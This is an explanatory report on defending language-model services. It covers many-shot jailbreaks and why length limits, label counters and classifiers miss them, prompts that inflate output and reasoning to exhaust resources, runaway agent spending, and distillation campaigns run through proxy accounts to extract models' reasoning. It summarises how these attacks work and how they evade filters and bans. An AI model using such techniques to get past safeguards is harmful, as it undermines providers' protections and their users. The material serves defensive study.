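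This is good evidence that a model can resist harmful examples without losing in-context learning, but only for one small model with a short context window. Ackerman and Panickssery suspected that sanitisation worked partly because the model was too weak to follow unfamiliar labels, so a stronger model might benefit less. On the first set of questions, the fine-tuned model still moved slightly towards harmful answers as the number of examples grew. They projected that jailbreaks would reappear at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times their model's capacity but about 3% of a million-token window.

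### Adding warnings and refusals to the prompt

A provider can also change the prompt before passing it to the model. In Anthropic's tests on Claude 2.0, attacks with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Placing 20 examples of refusals in front of the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%, while placing a warning about possible manipulation before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anthropic's summary presents this result as a success for methods that classify and modify prompts, but the test added the warning to every prompt and didn't require a classifier to identify the attacks. Anthropic left the effect on ordinary use for later work.

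Position seems to explain much of the difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues added a single exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time without the exchange, 58.0% with it at the beginning, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, right before the model's answer. The share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused rose only slightly, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another.

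Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models without the added refusal. Many-shot attacks succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, they succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. These rates are much lower than those for Claude 2.0 in 2024, though the newer models are no longer current either. The two studies used different questions and judges, so better safety training may explain only part of the gap.

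Other attacks worked better on the same models. On one of the two sets of harmful requests, Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker facing these models would have little reason to prefer a many-shot attack. As many-shot attacks become a smaller share of jailbreaks, a length threshold will catch a smaller share of jailbreaks, even if it still catches every many-shot attack.

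### Long inputs without harmful examples

In Anthropic's experiments, every added example also made the prompt longer, so either the number of examples or the length could have caused the effect. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by testing Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, with each set filling a 128,000-token context. The attacks' success depended mainly on the number of tokens, while the number of examples mostly affected the context length at which success began to fall.

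Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose, meaningless placeholder text, or a single repeated exchange. Jailbreaks still succeeded, and on Llama models harmless examples often worked better than harmful ones. A filter that looks for harmful examples would have only the instruction and the final question to flag in such a prompt.

The prompts in these experiments began with an instruction to play a secret role, which was itself a jailbreak attempt, so the results don't show that padding alone breaks a model. With an ordinary, safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. With question-and-answer examples, success typically peaked at only 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length, so a rule that flagged long prompts would have missed the early peak.

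The results of the two studies also differ on whether the subject of the examples matters. Anthropic found that examples from a single unrelated subject failed where varied ones succeeded, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the subject made little difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anthropic generated new ones. If the models' safety training had already covered similar public examples, the harmful content may have had little effect of its own, which would make length look more important than it is.

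The effect of context length is less predictable in agents. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks that required several tool calls, along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of the tasks without padding and at most half as many at 200,000 tokens. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout, though the researchers didn't test it on harmless tasks at the longest lengths because of the cost.

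An agent that refused less often wasn't necessarily more dangerous, because long contexts could also make it worse at completing tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them fell from about 80% to 40%, though both models were advertised as accepting at least a million tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the additional refusals had nothing to do with safety training. Those refusals may instead be part of the same decline in performance.

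If any filler works, length is one of the few features that all variants of the attack share, so a length rule could catch variants that a search for harmful examples would miss. But the rule's false-positive rate stays the same, because legitimate customers still send long documents. The weakness also affects those customers. A pharmacist who uploads 150,000 tokens of clinical guidelines and then asks about dangerous doses may get a refusal that a short prompt wouldn't have triggered, or an answer that the model would normally withhold. A long input is therefore a good reason to check the model's response more carefully, even though it gives little reason to suspect the sender.

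### Why safety classifiers miss more in long inputs

A separate safety classifier is the obvious extra check, but classifiers also have trouble with long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers by hiding short harmful passages in Wikipedia text. Their average detection rate fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at about 33,000 words.

To find out why, the researchers also filled inputs of the same lengths with repeated copies of the harmful passage. With these inputs, the detection rate fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the original decline must therefore have come from dilution, the shrinking share of harmful text in the input, and a smaller part from length itself. Measurements inside six of the classifiers support this explanation, showing that as the harmless text grew, the classifiers gave less weight to the harmful passage and their scores moved towards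 "safe".

Many-shot attacks had a similar effect, even though harmful text made up most of the prompt. The average detection rate of the six classifiers fell from 93.3% at 4,000 tokens to 39.4% at 64,000. But two classifiers caught practically everything, while another caught only 10.6%, mostly because the examples in the prompt disrupted the format of its output.

Chen, Wu and Hu restored detection by splitting long inputs into pieces of at most 512 words, checking each piece separately and flagging the whole input if any piece looked harmful. All six classifiers then caught every many-shot attack. The test contained only attacks, so it didn't measure false positives, which become more likely as the number of pieces grows. A harmless 100,000-word document has about 196 pieces. If errors on different pieces are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per piece gives the document an 18%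 chance of being flagged, and a rate of 1% gives it an 86% chance. Unless the threshold is stricter for longer documents, this method can flag harmless documents simply because they are long.

On a test that included harmless inputs, the method raised an average score combining precision and detection rate from 64.9 to 82.0. However, Chen, Wu and Hu had filtered the Wikipedia filler to remove any passage that at least one of several classifiers flagged as unsafe, which would have reduced false alarms. The score also improved with real chats, computer code or Chinese text as filler, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on Wikipedia. A provider would still need to measure false alarms on its own customers' documents before blocking anything.

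### Limiting tokens or counting embedded turns

A token cap is simple to enforce, but it has to be very low to stop many-shot jailbreaking. In the 2024 tests on Claude 2.0, a cap of 50,000 tokens would have left room for about 147 examples, and 128 were enough for success rates of 29% to 64%. With 16 examples, success was below 6% in every category. Limiting attackers to 16 would require a cap of about 5,500 tokens, which would block a ten-page contract. Attackers could still fit more examples under that cap by using shorter ones.

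Counting embedded turns is more specific than measuring length. An embedded turn is a passage inside a single message that looks like one speaker's part in a conversation. A many-shot prompt may contain hundreds of them, while even a long contract has none. The table compares a limit of 50,000 tokens with a limit of 16 embedded exchanges, each consisting of a question and its answer. The figures for legitimate requests are invented.

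| Request | Tokens | Embedded exchanges | Over the token limit | Over the exchange limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot attack with 128 examples | 44,000 | 128 | No | Yes |
| Jailbreak instruction with meaningless filler | 128,000 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Long contract | 80,000 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Exported customer-service chats | 30,000 | 200 | No | Yes |
| Sorting task with 100 solved examples | 15,000 | 100 | No | Yes |

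Each rule catches one of the attacks and misses the other. Counting exchanges does not flag the contract, but it does flag chat logs and legitimate uses of in-context learning, and it would also flag interview transcripts and play scripts. For most services these are probably rarer than long documents, so the exchange count would have a lower false-positive rate. However, a company that analyses customer calls might exceed the limit with nearly every request.

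Turns are also hard to recognise. Anthropic noted that a provider could monitor for repeated user and assistant labels, then tested attacks with different labels. Changing the labels affected the starting level of the power law but not its slope, and seemed to make the attack more effective. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes why labels may matter so little. A model can infer who is speaking from the style and meaning of the text, for instance by treating a short instruction as the user's, even when all the markers are missing. A counter that searches for particular labels can therefore miss every turn in a text that the model reads as a long conversation.

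A more reliable counter would look for alternating questions and answers, whatever their labels. It would also need to check the conversation history submitted through an API, because developers can write the assistant's earlier replies themselves. Consumer chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't allow this when Anthropic ran its study, so the standard attack required API access.

Embedded turns are most useful for deciding what to check next. A classifier can examine each exchange separately, so that the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute harmful content, and can distinguish a log of refund requests from a list of answers about weapons. It can also examine the final request on its own, which matters when the rest of the prompt is meaningless filler. A content moderator who uploads abusive chats for analysis would still trigger the classifier, so the provider also has to consider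 what the user asks for in the final request.

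## Resource exhaustion, where length and volume are the harm

In resource exhaustion, the harm is the computing time and money that requests consume, so limiting that consumption works whatever the user intends, whereas for jailbreaks, length and volume are at best clues to intent.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, compare limits with detectors. Attackers can adapt their inputs until a detector misses them, but a cap on output tokens applies the same limit to every reply. The cap also cuts short the replies of legitimate users who need longer ones, and the operator controls how often this happens by choosing where to set it. However, a cap limits only one quantity, and a request uses resources in several ways.

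### How a request uses up resources

A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input, working on many tokens at once. Part of this work treats each token separately and grows in proportion to the input's length. The other part, attention, relates tokens to one another and grows with the square of the length, so doubling the input quadruples it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, a study of attacks on reasoning models, give the cost of reading $L$ tokens as

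$$C_{\text{read}}=O\!\left(Ld^2+L^2d\right)$$

where $d$ is the width of the model's internal representation and $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. When $L$ is much smaller than $d$, the first term dominates and the cost rises almost in a straight line. For very long inputs, attention takes over.

The model then writes its reply one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the model, and attention has to cover the input and everything written so far. For $W$ written tokens, the cost is

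$$C_{\text{write}}=O\!\left(Wd^2+WLd+W^2d\right)$$

The middle term is the computation needed to attend to the input for every new token. A 1,000-token answer about a long contract therefore takes more computation than a 1,000-token answer to a short question.

While a model generates a reply, the server keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in memory so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. That memory, called the key-value cache, stays occupied until the reply ends. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that filled the cache on a shared server and made replies take up to 280 times as long to start.

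Reasoning models also write tokens to work through a problem before they answer. Users often can't see these tokens, but the model produces them the same way as the visible answer, so $W$ includes both.

The table shows three requests at illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Request | Input tokens | Hidden reasoning tokens | Visible answer tokens | Price of reading | Price of writing |
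|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long document, short summary | 200,000 | 0 | 200 | $0.60 | $0.003 |
| One-line prompt, long answer | 20 | 0 | 40,000 | under $0.001 | $0.60 |
| One-line prompt, long reasoning | 20 | 39,000 | 1,000 | under $0.001 | $0.60 |

All three cost about 60 cents. A limit of 100,000 input tokens would block only the first, and a limit on the length of the visible answer would block only the second.

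Requests with the same price can strain the server differently. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second. An output of 40,000 tokens then takes more than 13 minutes, and the cache holds an average of about 20,000 tokens during that time. The long document occupies ten times as much memory, but if the server finishes with it in ten seconds, it frees that memory 80 times sooner. Measured in tokens held multiplied by seconds, each one-line prompt uses about eight times as much memory as the document.

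Who is harmed depends on the service. A business that pays per token gets a larger bill. On a flat-fee subscription, as Liu and colleagues point out, the provider absorbs nearly all of the extra cost. On a small shared server, other users wait.

### What OWASP includes under unbounded consumption

OWASP's entry covers attacks that overload a system with floods of inputs of varying length, inputs that repeatedly exceed the context window, or queries that take unusually long to process. It also covers model extraction, which it treats as a form of heavy use, and side-channel attacks that reveal a model's weights or design.

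The entry includes denial of wallet, which means running up a bill that somebody else has to pay. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal definition to a 2021 paper by Kelly and colleagues on serverless computing, where customers pay for what their code uses instead of renting a server. An attacker can do financial damage this way without slowing the service.

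OWASP recommends limits on input size and request rate, timeouts, and caps on the number of queued and total actions. It also advises operators to stop any one user or request from consuming too many resources. It doesn't specifically recommend a cap on output tokens or spending, although a spending cap is the most direct protection against denial of wallet.

In its guidance on input threats, OWASP adds a limit on total use across all users and cumulative limits on chains of tool calls. It allows exceptions for services such as emergency dispatch and medical triage, where refusing a request could do more harm than the extra load.

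### Short prompts that produce long replies

*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32-token attack prompts on 13 open models, all small or old by current standards. The prompts made replies roughly 2 to 13 times as long as usual, and most replies ran to the maximum length.

The maximum output length largely determined how much damage the attack could do. On the Samantha model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, attack prompts produced an average of 944 tokens and ordinary prompts 232, a ratio of about 4. With a limit of 4,096, the averages were 3,952 and 314, a ratio of nearly 13, because ordinary responses rarely needed the extra room.

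Limits on the number of requests gave little protection. Dong and colleagues noted that many free services counted requests instead of tokens, so an attacker could do the most damage by making each request use as much computation as possible. When they set up their own cloud service and made 5 of its 100 users attackers, the other users waited much longer in the queue and the service completed very few requests.

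A perplexity filter could catch the prompts because they looked like gibberish, but a filter strict enough to stop them also flagged between 4.3% and 18.6% of legitimate queries, depending on the model. Alon and Kamfonas had a much lower false-alarm rate when they combined perplexity with length, but that would have helped little here because the legitimate queries were about as long as the attacks. Nine-tenths of the legitimate queries were machine translations from English, so the false-alarm rate might be lower on a service whose users mostly write in English.

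Dong and colleagues also warned against banning accounts just because they receive long outputs. A programmer who asks a model to work on a whole code repository may often get extremely long replies.

An operator could predict the length of a reply before the model starts writing. Protect AI's *The Cost of Being Wordy* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts prompts into five ranges of expected length. Its F1 score, which weights precision and detection rate equally, was about 0.85 on the company's own data. Its word-count estimates became less accurate for replies over 500 words. The company treats a request for a 400-page novel as an attack, but a hobbyist might send the same request. Until its false-positive rate on real traffic is known, the classifier is better suited to reserving capacity than to refusing requests.

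### Inflated reasoning

Prompts that cause excessive reasoning are harder to recognise because they can read like ordinary difficult questions. Liu and colleagues tested such prompts on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The models wrote an average of 18,759 tokens per prompt, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries. In a test on one open model, a perplexity filter combined with a language model that judged both the prompt and the start of the reply caught only 1.6% of the attacks.

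They then simulated a server on which 10% of requests were malicious. If malicious requests are a share $f$ of traffic and take a share $s$ of computing time, each one takes

$$r=\frac{s(1-f)}{f(1-s)}$$

times as much computing time as an ordinary request. The table applies this formula to their results.

| Cap on reply length, in tokens | Attackers' share of computing time | Time per malicious request, relative to an ordinary one | Fall in ordinary requests served per minute |
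|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4 times | 28.5% |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8 times | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12 times | 44.7% |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16 times | 49.8% |

The lower caps reduced the damage without identifying any attackers. But with a cap of 32,000 tokens, attackers who sent 1% of the requests still took 20.7% of the computing time.

The simulated server handled one request at a time, and the ordinary requests were short factual questions. On a service where many people ask hard mathematical questions, the gap between malicious and ordinary requests would be smaller, and a cap of 4,000 tokens would cut off much of the legitimate work. Gu and colleagues point out that operators have to set a reasoning limit before knowing how hard the next legitimate question will be.

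An operator who records only the visible answer will miss most of this computation. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026), which studies similar attacks on newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, counts reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens.

Heavy use may also come from the victim's account. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that hid difficult, irrelevant problems in public web pages. When an application read one of these pages for an innocent user, its model generated up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly. Limiting the account would contain the excess use, but suspending it would punish the victim.

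### Agents that keep spending

An agent can run up a large bill even when nobody is attacking it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that an agent can keep making model and tool calls indefinitely unless a limit on turns, time, retries or spending stops it.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of agents overspending, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days. The reports show that overspending recurs across independently developed software, but not how common it is, because Khan searched specifically for such cases.

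The cost of a loop grows faster than the number of calls because each call usually includes all the earlier tool results. If the starting prompt has $P$ tokens and every result adds $T$, the model reads a total of

$$NP+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}T$$

tokens over $N$ calls. With a 2,000-token prompt and 1,000-token results, ten calls read 65,000 tokens and cost about $0.20 at the input price above. A hundred calls read 5.15 million and cost $15.45, about 79 times as much. Even the last call has only 101,000 input tokens, so a limit of 150,000 tokens per request would never stop the loop. Caching makes the repeated tokens cheaper, but their number still grows in the same way.

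Someone who controls a tool the agent already uses can exploit this growth by returning bulky results that encourage more calls. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the median attack session cost $0.72 and the most expensive cost $3.40, while no harmless session cost more than $0.025. The harmless sessions involved a different task, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the attack. In a better-controlled experiment with bulky tool results, keeping old results in full raised the average cost by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or summarising them.

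Summarising also preserved most of the agent's ability to finish its work. Agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results on one provider's model, and 11 of 12 on another's. Agents whose earlier results were deleted completed only 2 of 12 on each model.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against a combination of limits on tokens, context growth, tool calls and spending. Together, the limits stopped every attack at each of three settings. The growth limit usually triggered first, and at the middle setting it wrongly triggered in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. But the middle setting allowed only 50,000 input tokens per session. A coding agent with several hundred thousand tokens of source files in its context would exceed that on its first call.

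The other limits interrupted more legitimate work. At the middle setting, the limit on consecutive tool calls stopped all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, agents with a fixed budget of $0.10 completed 13 of 24 tasks. The budget stopped nine others after they reached nine of their ten milestones, so the user paid for almost the whole task and got no finished result. When the budget could rise to $0.16 as the agent made verified progress, agents completed 22 tasks. The larger budget alone may explain the improvement, without the link to progress.

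An agent can also give its best answer when it reaches a limit. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested this approach on 217 runs with questions that tended to cause loops. With budget controls, the share of runs that ended without an answer fell from 14.7% to zero, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, and token use fell by about 12%. The benefit would be smaller for agents that rarely loop.

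### What each limit misses

| Limit | What it restricts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Floods of requests | A small number of very expensive requests |
| Input tokens per request | Very long prompts | Long replies, hidden reasoning and loops of moderately sized calls |
| Output tokens per request | Replies that don't end | Long inputs and large numbers of requests |
| Money per day or month | The total bill | Short bursts that overload a server |

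An output limit controls the cost of reasoning only if it includes hidden reasoning tokens. Khan says providers charge for hidden tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, and therefore excludes reasoning models from the main guarantee of a budget-control program. Developers need to check whether their provider's limit includes these tokens.

Limits that each look strict can together permit a large bill. Suppose a service allows 1,000 requests a minute, each with up to 10,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. At the illustrative prices, each request can cost $0.09, so the maximum is $90 a minute, or about $130,000 a day. Gu and colleagues likewise warn that attackers can respect the limit at each stage of a system and still overload the whole system. A spending limit avoids this problem because it applies to the total.

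A spending limit has to take effect before the money is gone. Khan tested several ways of keeping agents within a budget of $0.0054. With limits on the number of steps, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the budget, or about 7.5 cents. Programs that checked the cost after each call let one call go over budget before they stopped the agent. Reserving enough money before each call to cover its highest possible cost prevented overspending, but the default method set aside four to six times the actual cost, so an agent could have to stop while it still had enough money for another call.

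Agents that share a budget can overspend even when each one checks it first. If two agents see that $1 remains and both start a $1 task, they will spend $2. In Khan's test, agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock on the shared budget, but never when a lock let only one agent claim money at a time.

Spending limits are especially useful against stolen API keys. A thief can send requests that look exactly like the owner's, so prompt and reply lengths may not reveal the theft. Under a rate limit of 2 million input tokens a minute, the thief could spend $6 a minute on input alone, or $8,640 a day. A $500 monthly cap would stop the spending after about 83 minutes, but it would also shut down the owner's product until someone raised the cap or the month ended. A separate budget for each key would limit the loss and keep the owner's other keys working.

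A limit on total traffic can protect a server no matter how many accounts an attacker uses, but it may turn away many legitimate users. Gu and colleagues tested an image-recognition system that handled easy images on the user's device and sent difficult ones to a shared cloud model. During an attack, a global limit on requests from unauthenticated users reduced the 99th-percentile waiting time for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the cloud refused 52.1% of legitimate unauthenticated requests, up from 2.8% without the limit. The device had to process those images itself, and overall accuracy for legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

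## Query volumes in reported distillation campaigns

In model extraction, unlike resource exhaustion, the computing cost of the queries is only a small part of the harm, because a customer who pays for every request can still train a rival model on the answers. As with jailbreaks, the provider has to infer what the traffic is for, usually starting from the number of queries. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published figures on campaigns they had detected, and some of the figures are detailed enough to work out how many queries each account sent.

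### How a model can be copied through its answers

Distillation starts with a set of prompts. A developer sends them to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to give the same answers to the same prompts. For $n$ prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

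which gets smaller as the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's answers. The developer never needs to see the inside of the teacher, so ordinary API access is enough.

Each answer illustrates only one case, so a student trained on a few may memorise them without learning the general skill. Training a student to handle 50 kinds of programming task in each of 20 languages, with 100 examples per combination, would take 100,000 queries. The student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

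Distilling a narrow skill can take far fewer queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used 3,000 queries to improve a small model's performance on school mathematics. An account allowed 1,000 requests a minute could send that many in three minutes.

The number of queries needed also depends on what each answer contains. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning can teach a student model more than the final answer does, so providers often show users only a summary of it. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that OpenAI trained copies of the same student on either the full reasoning or the summaries and final answers, and that those trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Someone who can extract the full reasoning may get the same improvement from fewer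 queries, which would explain why so many of the reported campaigns tried to extract it.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google Cloud offers distillation as a service. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, defines illicit distillation as an unauthorised campaign that is covert and "industrial-scale". The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* requires systematic and unauthorised use, with no minimum size. Training a small model on 3,000 answers without permission wouldn't meet Anthropic's definition. Published campaigns are therefore large partly because companies look for large ones, and their sizes don't indicate how many smaller copiers go unnoticed.

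### What the companies have reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and the model's reply. In September, Anthropic made further allegations against all three and also accused Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives the totals Anthropic attributes to each company.

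| Company accused | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total |

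MiniMax's campaign was the largest of the three in February, and Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model midway through the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that counted only queries might have missed this shift, because the total may not have changed. Ordinary customers also move to new models quickly, so the shift is much stronger evidence of distillation once a provider has linked the accounts.

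Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the accused companies got around this through proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

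A relay is a service that forwards its customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, for customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly showed them Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

These totals are a poor measure of how much training data a company collected. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in a pipeline that Zhipu used to extract Claude's reasoning. It attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period, most of them to clean up text that Zhipu had already harvested. DeepSeek's earlier traffic included requests for Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's training. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, which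 had got them from intermediaries between users and Claude. A company that buys transcripts doesn't have to send the queries itself, so limiting its accounts would not reduce the data it gets this way.

Google and OpenAI have described smaller campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any.

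OpenAI's post of 30 September concerns another attempt to extract hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports the figures in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, a news report for CyberScoop. OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it observed 16,000 prompts fitting the same extraction pattern, sent by 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

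### Queries per account per day

The average number of queries that each account sent per day is

$$q=\frac{\text{exchanges}}{\text{accounts}\times\text{days}}$$

The companies give all three figures for only some campaigns. Where a company reports a figure such as "over 151 million", the table lists only the number.

| Campaign, as alleged | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
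| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 90 | 480 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot relay | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The average of 480 is calculated as if the same 3,500 accounts operated for all three months. Anthropic reports 3,500 accounts at the campaign's peak, and says it banned a pool of nearly 5,000. If 5,000 accounts had been active throughout, the average would be about 340.

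The February figures don't include dates. They average about 670 exchanges per account, which would be 95 a day over a week or 22 a day over a month. Some accounts sent far more than this average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which means an average of at least 3,400 per account and possibly ten times that. The number of accounts in the campaign Google reported is also unknown. If its 100,000 prompts were sent over a month, the average would be about 3,300 a day for a single account, or about three a day each for a thousand accounts.

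All the averages in the table are far below normal API rate limits. At 860 requests a day, an account sends one every 100 seconds, while Anthropic's lowest standard limit is 1,000 a minute. Rate limits can't be the main reason for using so many accounts, because one customer with the highest standard limit, 13,000 requests a minute, could send 151 million in about eight days if the prompts were short enough to stay within the token limits. The extra accounts mainly let a campaign reach the models from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access, and continue when some accounts were banned.

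A daily limit could work better against the heaviest campaigns. A person using a chat window would have to send a message every minute for eight hours to reach 480 messages. That volume is normal for an API customer, since a coding agent can make hundreds of calls in an afternoon.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has a million legitimate accounts, of which 1% send more than 300 requests a day, and that all 3,500 accounts in a campaign like Alibaba's do too. A threshold of 300 would flag 13,500 accounts, and 26% of the flags would be correct. That precision is far higher than the 0.9% in the first worked example above, because a campaign with thousands of accounts raises the base rate. The threshold would be a good way to choose accounts for closer inspection. But if 10% of the legitimate accounts exceeded 300, as they might on a service for developers, only 3.4% of the flags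 would be correct.

The same approach would not work against the relay, because a limit low enough to catch accounts sending six requests a day would also flag a large share of ordinary customers. The campaign against OpenAI averaged only two matching prompts per user. A provider might still catch individual accounts if some sent far more requests than others. If 1% of the relay's accounts had sent half its requests, those 54 accounts would have averaged about 280 a day and the rest fewer than three.

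An account used in one campaign may also carry other traffic. The relay's accounts belonged to a proxy network, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A daily limit applies to all of an account's traffic, so it might catch a busy proxy account even when each campaign's share is small. Exceeding the limit would show that the account was busy, but not that anyone was using it for distillation.

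Even a limit that works may only change how many accounts the copier needs. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1.7 million exchanges a day. Under a strict limit of 100 exchanges per account per day, it would have needed about 16,800 accounts, fewer than the proxy network Anthropic described in February was already running. To match the relay's six a day per account, it would have needed about 280,000.

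### What gave the campaigns away

OpenAI identified users who sent two suspicious prompts a day from the content of those prompts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's requests carried a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. The attack on Gemini used an instruction about which language the model should reason in.

A fixed prompt isn't enough on its own to identify distillation, since any company that builds an app on a language model sends the same standing instructions with every request. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which could come from any business customer. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The useful measure of volume is therefore the number of similar prompts across the whole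 service. In OpenAI's case, the number of suspicious users nearly quadrupled in three or four days, which would be easy to see in a count of matching prompts but impossible to see in any one account.

Accounts can also be linked by how they pay and when they are active. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to spread the load, partly to avoid detection. Accounts in other campaigns were harder to link. Moonshot used several types of account, and Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes.

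Narrow subject matter is a less consistent sign. Most of the campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, but Google's analysts noticed the breadth of the questions, which suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning across many tasks in other languages. A relay passes on whatever its customers ask, so its requests can be as varied as anyone else's. Legitimate users can also look coordinated. Khilar found that ordinary evaluation runs triggered one monitor as often as distillation did.

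Failed requests can reveal a distillation attempt, as they can a jailbreak attempt. Anthropic describes a lab that tried over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning, before starting a larger campaign with the few techniques that had worked. The vast majority of the test requests failed, so a count of rejections could have revealed the testing, though probably not the larger campaign.

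Several weak signs can together provide strong evidence, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, and the likelihood ratios are 10 for a fixed prompt, 30 for a shared payment card and 20 for synchronised timing. If these signs were independent, their combined ratio would be 6,000, and an account with all three would have a 38% chance of belonging to a campaign.

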